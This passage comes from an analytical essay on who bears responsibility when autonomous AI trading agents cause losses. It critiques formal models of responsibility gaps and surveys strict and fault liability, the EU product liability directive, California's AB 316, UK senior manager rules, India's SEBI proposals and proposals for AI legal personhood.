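2. To foresee such an outcome, each member has to predict how the others will respond. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody can do this with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop.
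3. By the foreseeability bound, the shares in a loop of |*C*| members therefore add up to at most |*C*| × (1 − Λ).
4. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|*C*min|, where |*C*min| is the number of members in the smallest loop.

For a loop of three, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through an imaginary trading system with 10 people, 8 agents and a smallest loop of three. Its lowest compound autonomy, Λ, is 0.621, so the shares can add up to 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, which is more than the required 1. If the agents become slightly more independent and Λ rises to 0.7, the shares can add up to only 0.9, and nobody can bear the remaining 10 per cent.

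Even below the threshold, the allocation may not be what people want. Suppose a loop has one trader and two software agents, with Λ at 0.621. The trader can bear at most 38 per cent of the responsibility, so at least 62 per cent must go to the agents, which can neither pay compensation nor lose a licence. The formula also implies nearly the opposite of the many-hands problem, in that full allocation becomes easier as the loop grows, because each extra member brings some foresight and can therefore take a share. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten.

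Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups. Some responsibility was left over in every group above the threshold and in none below it. But they calculated the leftover as 1 − |*C*min| × (1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ is above the threshold, so the tests could not have come out differently. They say that the tests check the model's internal consistency, not whether it fits real systems.

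### Foresight is not a share

The weakest part of the argument is the foreseeability bound, which treats a probability as a share of responsibility. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills her. He could have foreseen her death with a probability of only 1/6, so the bound caps his share of responsibility at 1/6. Since nobody else contributed, the other five-sixths belongs to no one. Hardly anyone would accept that. He is fully responsible because he knowingly took a terrible risk, even though she would probably have survived.

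This example has no AI and no feedback loop, so it also counts against Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that groups without such loops can always allocate responsibility fully.

The second step of the proof also seems to have a gap. If an outcome occurs on nine days out of ten, anyone can foresee it with a probability of 0.9 without knowing anything about the agents' beliefs. A formula in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's overall probability, but the final bound of 1 − Λ omits it. If the gap is real, whether the axioms conflict depends mainly on how rare the outcome is. They conflict over sufficiently rare outcomes however little autonomy the agents have, and may not conflict over common ones even if the agents have a great deal.

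Even if the proof can be repaired, the theorem covers only one mathematical model and only responsibility that rests on individual members. A society can avoid the conflict by giving up one of the axioms. A society that adopts liability without fault gives up the foreseeability bound, because a firm that must pay for whatever its agents do owes the full amount no matter how little anyone could foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that organisations can choose what to give up, and that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

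They also claim that audits and better explanations can't solve the problem without reducing the agents' autonomy. But they define autonomy so that an agent has less of it when its supervisor can infer more of its beliefs, which means better explanations can reduce it. Suppose better reports let the supervisor of the agent with a compound autonomy of 0.72 infer 30 per cent of its beliefs instead of 20 per cent. The agent's compound autonomy falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, which is below the threshold for a loop of three, although the agent may act exactly as before.

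The worry behind the theorem does not depend on its mathematics. Thompson observes that after a disaster such as a large oil spill, investigators can find everyone who made a mistake and still find that the harm far exceeds the sum of those mistakes. He suggests looking at who designed the organisation, or failed to redesign it once its defects were visible.

### Who is responsible for the gap?

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) take a similar approach using logic. They start from a strict test, under which someone is responsible for a bad outcome only if they could have guaranteed it would not happen, whatever anyone else did.

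In their main example, two factories on a river each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump its pollutant, and factory B sees A's choice before deciding. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because B could have saved the fish. If A dumps, neither factory meets the test for responsibility. B can no longer save the fish, and A could not have guaranteed their survival, because B might have dumped anyway.

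But A could have made sure that somebody would be responsible. If it had held back, B would have been responsible for any dead fish. Jiang and Naumov say that A therefore has *second-order responsibility*, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible.

Offices work in much the same way. If a conference assigns a paper to a reviewer who never reads it, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigns anyone, there is a gap, and the chair is second-order responsible for it. If the chair falls ill and nobody appoints a replacement, there is a second-order gap. At Knight Capital, nobody was assigned to check the technician's work on the eight servers. The managers who could have assigned someone were responsible in something like this second-order sense.

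Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* people or programs each act once, in turn, and together could have avoided the bad outcome, then at least one of them has responsibility of order *n* or lower. But a high order may understate what somebody did. Suppose three factories have 20 kilograms each, and only the first dumps. It has killed the fish by itself, and Chockler and Halpern's formula gives it degree 1. Under Jiang and Naumov's test it has only third-order responsibility, because either of the other two could have killed the fish later.

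The main alternative is to hold a group responsible. If the first factory holds back and the other two dump, those two could have guaranteed the fish's survival only together. Jiang and Naumov worry that each would then blame the other. Under their approach, the second factory is responsible because it could have held back and left the third to answer for any harm.

Checking an approval procedure for gaps before anyone uses it would be useful, but it can be very hard. Jiang and Naumov show that checking that responsibility up to order *d* leaves no gap is a "Π₂d₊₁-complete" problem. Roughly, for *d* = 1 it is as hard as any question of the form "for every choice these people make, is there a choice those people can make, such that for every choice the rest make, the result is acceptable?" Each higher order adds two more layers of choices to the question. Computer scientists believe that even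 the *d* = 1 case is harder than the NP-complete problem of verifying a neural network.

This describes the worst case, and a small procedure is easy to check. Twenty people who each make one yes-or-no decision can produce about a million combinations, which a computer can go through quickly. Sixty people can produce more than 10¹⁸.

The theory fits a chain of approvals better than a market, because it assumes that everyone acts in a fixed order and knows what those before them did. If the two factories decide at the same time, the gap grows, since B can then escape responsibility even when A holds back. Jiang and Naumov point out that traffic rules reduce such gaps by settling who must give way. A firm can do the same by having its risk manager decide after the developer, and after seeing the developer's test results.

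### Logs, named owners and joint liability

To work out how responsible a person or program was, investigators need to know what would have happened if they had acted differently. For the client's £100,000 loss, investigators would need the version of the agent that was running, the news report it received, the limits in force, and the names of the people who approved them. With a decision log that records all this, the firm can rerun the afternoon's events with the false-news filter working and see whether the loss disappears. If the agent chooses its words partly at random, the firm needs to record those choices too, or run the test many times.

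Each company's log covers only its own part. The firm's log shows that the false report arrived, but not why the data supplier let it through. The companies therefore need to agree in advance what each will record and who may see it after a loss. Even then, if nobody was assigned to watch for a danger, the logs can't show who should have noticed it.

Thompson proposes that organisations appoint particular people to monitor the organisation's structure and correct its defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they don't. These overseers should be independent of the people they watch and know the organisation well. He admits that these two aims conflict, because overseers learn most from colleagues who have become friends. He also finds it ironic that his remedy for having too many people involved is to add more, though with more precise duties.

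In the example, the most useful owner would be someone responsible for the handover between the data supplier and the vendor, since each thought the other was checking the reports. The owner, like anyone who accepts responsibility in advance, needs the power to stop the agent. Britain's senior managers regime already makes named people responsible within financial firms.

Investigators may be reluctant to name anyone afterwards. The 9/11 Commission said it did not aim to assign individual blame, and one of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands the political calculation but thinks it had serious drawbacks, because a report that ignores what individuals did is a poor guide for their successors.

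Joint liability lets the victim collect before the shares are settled. Chockler and Halpern illustrate it with Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, and each thrower has degree of responsibility 1/2. Under *joint and several liability*, a standard doctrine in American law, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy, rather than just $50, if Billy has no money. Similarly, the client could recover her £100,000 from the trading firm and leave it to argue with the vendor and the data supplier about who owes what.

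The doctrine can be hard on a rich company that played a small part. But such a company can often choose its partners, which the client who lost £100,000 cannot do, and it has good reason to pick ones that keep proper logs and can pay their share.

Joint liability works less well when nobody knows whether a contributor made any difference. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. If the neighbour catches a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying. For a cold that costs $300, this suggests a payment of $100. A court could apply the same method to a trading program that raised the chance of a crash, if someone could estimate that chance with and without the program.

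## Who must pay or answer under present law?

Joint liability lets a victim collect from any one of several liable parties, but the law must first settle which parties are liable and whether a party that took care still owes anything. When an AI agent loses a client's money, five parties might be liable.

| Candidate | What it knows | What it can prevent | What it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the system, but rarely how each customer uses it | Faults in the design | A great deal if it is a large company, little if it is a start-up |
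| Deployer | The use, the clients and its own limits, but often not how the system works inside | Unsuitable uses, and large losses if it caps or stops the system | Usually a fair amount, because regulators require many financial firms to hold capital |
| Operator | What the screen shows | Part of a loss that is already happening | Very little |
| Senior manager | What staff report | Deployment without tests, staff or limits | A fine, but rarely a large loss |
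| The system itself | Its inputs | Whatever its design makes it avoid | Nothing, because it owns nothing |

The deployer is the best party overall to hold responsible, because it chose how to use the system, can refuse or stop it, and can usually pay. A client who dealt only with the deployer then doesn't need to find out who trained the model. The deployer can try to recover money from the developer, although a small firm that buys from a large AI company may have had to sign away that right.

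Senior managers could rarely cover a large loss, but the threat of a fine gives them a personal reason to insist on tests that the firm might otherwise put off.

### Fault and strict liability

Under *fault liability*, a party pays for harm only if it took less care than it should have. Under *strict liability*, it pays even if it was careful.

In 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken adrift, the American judge Learned Hand proposed testing for negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its amount. Suppose a firm's trading program has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing £50 million of harm to other people, and better testing and monitoring would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent at a cost of £300,000 a year. The expected harm would fall from £500,000 a year to £100,000, so the firm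 would spend £300,000 to prevent £400,000 of expected harm.

Suppose also that the program earns the firm £350,000 a year before it pays for care. What the firm does then depends on the rule:

| Rule | The firm's best choice | Firm's yearly result | Society's yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Run the program without care | +£350,000 | −£150,000 |
| Fault | Run it with care | +£50,000 | −£50,000 |
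| Strict liability | Don't run it | 0 | 0 |

Under the fault rule, the firm takes care because it would expect to pay £500,000 a year if it were careless. But a careful firm pays nothing for the remaining £100,000 of expected harm, so it runs a program that costs society more than it earns. Under strict liability, the firm has to pay for that harm too, so it gives up the program. The economist Steven Shavell set out this difference in 1980.

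Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply. To apply the fault rule well, a judge has to work out after the event what the firm should have spent and how much that spending would have helped. This is hard for ordinary code and harder for a network that nobody can fully explain. Under strict liability, the firm makes these estimates before it deploys the program, and the court only has to decide whether the program caused the harm.

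In the example, the whole £50 million counts as a loss to society, but in financial markets much of it may be offset by other traders' gains. On the afternoon of the false bankruptcy report, the client lost £200,000 by selling at £6, but whoever bought those shares gained about as much once the price returned to £10. If such gains offset £40 million of the £50 million, the expected loss to society without care is only £100,000 a year. The program is then worth running, and spending £300,000 on care isn't worthwhile. Strict liability for the full £50 million would still stop the program. This is one reason many legal systems are reluctant to make people pay strangers for purely financial losses.

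### When the firm cannot pay

Now suppose the firm has only £10 million to lose. Under strict liability it can expect to pay £100,000 a year if it is careless (1 per cent of £10 million) and £20,000 if it is careful. Care saves it £80,000 but costs £300,000, so it runs the program without taking care. On average, the firm keeps £250,000 a year and society loses £150,000, the same loss as with no liability. The firm would also skip the care under the fault rule, because being careful would save it only £100,000.

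Shavell called this the *judgment-proof problem* in 1986, after people who have too little money to pay what a court orders. It can even make strict liability the worse of the two rules. Take a firm with £32 million:

- Under the fault rule, it makes £50,000 a year if it is careful and £30,000 if it isn't, so it takes care.
- Under strict liability, it makes £30,000 if it is careless but loses £14,000 if it is careful, because care no longer frees it from liability. So it runs the program carelessly.

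A legislature that wants strict liability to work must therefore ensure that firms can pay. It could require the firm to insure the full £50 million. If the insurer can check the firm's precautions, the premium will be about £100,000 for a careful firm and £500,000 for a careless one, plus the insurer's own costs. The small firm then faces the same choice as a rich one and gives the program up. If the program earned £450,000, the firm would run it, take the precautions and keep £50,000.

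If the insurer can't tell which firms are careful, it will charge them all £500,000, and even the better program will stop. Insurers of opaque systems would therefore need to see test results and decision logs. They would also have to worry about firms that use the same language model, because one fault in it could produce hundreds of claims in a week, when insurers can normally expect a few at a time.

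A capital rule requiring the firm to hold £50 million of its own gives it the same reason to be careful, but no insurer inspects the firm. If the extra £40 million costs the firm even 1 per cent a year more than it earns on the money, the rule costs £400,000 a year, more than the original program makes. Capital rules are more practical for a large bank, whose funds already cover many different risks.

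### The useful programs that strict liability would stop

The main objection to strict liability is that it deters useful systems. The objection holds in the example if the program also makes trading cheaper for other investors, which is worth £120,000 a year to them, and the firm can't charge them for it. Society then gains £70,000 a year from the program if the firm takes care. Strict liability still stops the program because the firm would lose £50,000 a year, while the fault rule lets it run.

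So the better rule depends on who gets the benefits. If the firm can charge for them, its prices can cover the harm that remains, and strict liability stops only programs that should stop. If most of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, as with medical research that others can copy, the fault rule may be better. A subsidy could also keep such a program going while victims are still compensated, if someone can measure the benefit.

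### Europe's product liability law

The EU applies a form of strict liability to defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states must write the new rules into their own law. The new directive counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

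The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built in. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can also claim from the importer. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, which would include a trading firm that writes its own agent. A firm that buys an agent usually doesn't count unless it substantially modifies the agent before putting it to use.

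Victims have to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so courts still have to make some of the judgements that strict liability is supposed to avoid. A self-driving car can hit somebody without being defective, for example, and a court has to decide how safe such a car should be.

The directive requires courts to take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Its recitals, which explain its purpose and guide its interpretation, add in the text published by the Council of the European Union that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Matthias's lift manufacturer could not escape liability by proving that nobody had programmed the lift to do what it did.

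Opacity makes it hard to prove a defect, and the European Parliament and Council gave victims several kinds of help. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can protect trade secrets in the process. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

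- the manufacturer fails to disclose this evidence
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

A further presumption applies when a claimant would find it excessively difficult, particularly for technical reasons, to prove the defect or its link to the damage. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The Council of the European Union's text gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes their case hard to prove. Suppose a household robot starts dropping a patient it used to lift safely, just after an update, and other owners report the same. The patient could rely on that pattern without knowing which weights had changed. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions,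 for example with logs showing that the robot worked properly.

Manufacturers are also not liable if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for opaque systems, but it doesn't excuse every neural network. The test is the most advanced knowledge anyone could obtain, not what the manufacturer knew, and engineers can often discover bad behaviour by running a network they can't explain. A manufacturer who never tried the robot on a wet floor should not succeed with this defence. The hard cases will be faults that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed. Member states can exclude the defence for some kinds of product.

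### Financial losses and the withdrawn directive

None of this helps the client whose shares the program sold for £6. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. They can't claim for property they use only for work, or for data they use for work. They can claim for losses that follow from the damage it covers, such as income an injured person can't earn. But under the Council of the European Union's text, purely economic loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy should not by themselves lead to liability. Matthias's lift manufacturer would therefore owe nothing under the directive for the missed meeting, but would owe compensation if the lift injured people by learning to close its doors on their arms.

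The directive also leaves the judgment-proof problem largely unsolved. Manufacturers can't exclude or limit their liability to a victim by contract, and national law can't cap it, but the directive doesn't require them to insure or hold capital. It allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of manufacturers that are insolvent or no longer exist, but doesn't require them to.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of the gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, which could have been brought against deployers as well as developers and covered financial losses where national law recognises them. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a party's fault had led to the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal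 in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who suffer a purely financial loss have to rely on contracts, financial regulation and each country's ordinary law of fault.

### The defence that California abolished

A narrower California law, AB 316, has applied since 1 January 2026 to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

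The law creates no new duty to pay. Plaintiffs must still prove their case under ordinary rules, which in California generally make people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and other people's share of the fault. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted.

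AB 316 thus rules out one version of the responsibility gap but leaves another open. A trading firm can't argue in a Californian court that its network made its own decision, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that an unusual rhythm of sales would freeze a pension company's payments. This distinction seems sensible, because the first argument would excuse careless firms as well as careful ones, while the second depends on what the firm knew and did.

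The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the California Federation of Labor Unions among the bill's supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, among its opponents. Even with the law in force, the pensioners might get nothing, because California courts generally don't allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court refused such claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a gas leak near Los Angeles.

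### Who answers inside a British financial firm

For a client, the contract with the firm is usually the first place to look, because a promise such as the £50,000 guarantee binds the firm however its program works. In Britain, a retail client can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay compensation without a court case.

Regulators can act against individuals too. Britain introduced its senior managers regime for banks in 2016, after few executives had faced any consequences for the financial crisis, and later extended it to most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of his or her responsibilities. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority can act against managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent rule breaches in their own area, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Managers must also take reasonable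 steps to ensure that the business they are responsible for is effectively controlled.

No senior manager role is dedicated to AI. DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus* explains that, in large firms, the FCA expects the chief operations function and the risk function to cover technology, including AI. Other senior managers are responsible for the AI their own areas use. The head of trading therefore can't leave responsibility for a trading agent to the technology department.

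"Reasonable steps" is a fault standard, so a manager who did everything reasonable isn't liable for what the agent did. The standard also applies to systems that a manager neither built nor fully understood. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly managed the supplier that ran the platform. The regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

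The two amounts serve different purposes. Abarca's fine could not have compensated TSB's customers, but it showed other managers that they can't rely on a supplier's assurances without checking them. The same reasoning should apply to a manager who accepts an AI vendor's word that its agent can handle a market halt.

### The Mills Review

In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a report by its executive director Sheldon Mills on how AI could change financial services for consumers by 2030. According to Mondaq's summary, firms in wholesale markets, where banks and funds trade with one another, should not assume that the findings apply to them.

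The review describes five levels of autonomy. At the first three, AI assists on request, plans and acts jointly with a person, or leads while a person guides it. According to the review, the senior managers regime works well at these levels. At the fourth, AI prepares the work and a person signs off the key steps. At the fifth, it carries out approved actions while a person monitors. Mondaq reports that the review predicts problems at the last two levels. If a system is opaque and its behaviour drifts over time, it may be hard to identify which manager was really in charge of it, or for that manager to show that they took reasonable steps.

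This may matter sooner than 2030. Nearly half of the firms in the October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA already had agents that could act within defined restrictions. The review suggests clearer guidance on reasonable steps and better tools for testing systems before and after deployment, but it recommends no new senior manager roles. That seems right, because a "head of AI" would probably know less than the head of trading about what a trading agent should do, and might give the head of trading an excuse.

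The review also covers consumers who ask a general-purpose chatbot, instead of a financial firm, what to do with their money. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that four in five less experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest. Only 40 per cent of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on such a tool's advice. The review recommended that the FCA examine within three to six months how its rules should treat these tools. So far the FCA has asked AI providers to add clear disclaimers, which may warn consumers but do not entitle them to compensation.

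### Good practice without new rules

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published its findings on good and poor practice in firms' use of AI. The findings cover AI tools that firms build, buy or find embedded in other systems. The firm remains responsible for the outputs and outcomes of all three, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

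National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* says that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. Staff had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Some of these failings resemble those at Knight Capital and Citigroup. The FCA wants senior managers to seek expert help where they need it, and human oversight to be more than a formality. The Paypers adds that firms must report significant AI failures and near misses.

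The FCA's findings create no new requirements. The FCA presents its 20 short case studies as illustrations, prescribes no single model of governance, and leaves each firm to decide what is proportionate. That may disappoint the lawyers who had asked for clearer rules. In January, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that they were concerned gaps in the rules could leave senior managers answering for AI failures.

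The findings do leave managers uncertain about how much testing is enough before they approve an agent, because "proportionate" doesn't specify an amount. But a precise list would have gaps, as rules always do, and firms might do only what it required. At present, the public mostly hears about managers who failed. The FCA could reduce the uncertainty without such a list by publishing decisions in which it found a manager's steps sufficient.

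Parliament may loosen the regime. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that a bill to remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements had reached committee stage in the House of Lords.

### India and international standards

In November 2024, India's markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), proposed making the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of any AI tool they use, whether they built it or bought it. In June 2025 it proposed that each firm put senior managers with technical expertise in charge of overseeing its models throughout their use, and that it tell clients when AI affects them directly.

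SEBI also treats opacity as a reason for extra duties. Its 2025 rules for retail investors' trading algorithms distinguish "white box" algorithms, whose logic the user can see and reproduce, from "black box" ones. Anyone who provides a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on it. A named party must therefore state in advance what the algorithm is supposed to do, although the report won't make a neural network's weights intelligible.

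When the broker alone is responsible, clients know whom to ask. But a developer that has sold the same faulty model to fifty brokers may face no regulator, and the brokers can recover their losses only if their contracts allow it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also consulted on AI in 2026. Its recommendations have no legal force until national authorities adopt them.

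### Could the system itself be liable?

Under most countries' law, an AI system is property or a service, not a person, so nobody can sue it. The law can treat something other than a human being as a person, as it does with companies, which have their own money and debts. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2020 Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

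Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, revive the proposal in a more limited form. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer for practical reasons and can separate, and they think it is a mistake to ask whether an AI is really a person. In their view, a society could make an AI agent subject to sanctions and let it make contracts without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

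Leibo and colleagues' strongest case is an agent with no owner. Suppose somebody builds an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. The builder dies, and years later the agent harms someone. Leibo and colleagues compare the agent to a ship. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind several companies, so maritime law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, a court can have the ship sold to pay the debt. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

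For this to work, people must be able to identify the agent and reach it. Leibo and colleagues suggest registration with a trusted authority or a cryptographic identity. But unlike a ship, which is valuable and hard to copy, an agent can move its money within seconds, and a court that seizes one copy of its software may leave many others running. The claimant would collect only what the agent held when the court acted.

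The more serious objection, raised by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in 2017, is that people might use electronic persons to avoid their own liability. If the firm with the £50 million risk could transfer its program to an electronic person that owned £10,000, running the program carelessly would cost that person £100 a year in expected payments and cost the firm nothing. Firms can already try something similar with a subsidiary that has little money, and courts only occasionally make the parent company pay. A legal status for AI would therefore need minimum capital or insurance, and a rule that developers and deployers remain liable for their own carelessness.

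With those safeguards, personhood would add little whenever somebody can find the owner. It might help with agents that have no owner, but courts may not need it even there. American authorities can already bring cases against property without treating it as a person, as in *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins*. Leibo and colleagues might reply that a duty an agent can be made to pay for is already one piece of the bundle, in which case the disagreement is partly about words.

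Some legislatures have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Since 2024, Utah has forbidden its public bodies to recognise AI or bodies of water as legal persons. New Zealand, by contrast, made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. The river needed people to speak for it, but someone harmed by an AI agent with no owner needs somebody who can pay. A simpler way to provide one than making the agent a legal person is to require banks and server companies to identify a responsible owner before they serve an agent, and to suspend its account when they can no longer reach that owner.
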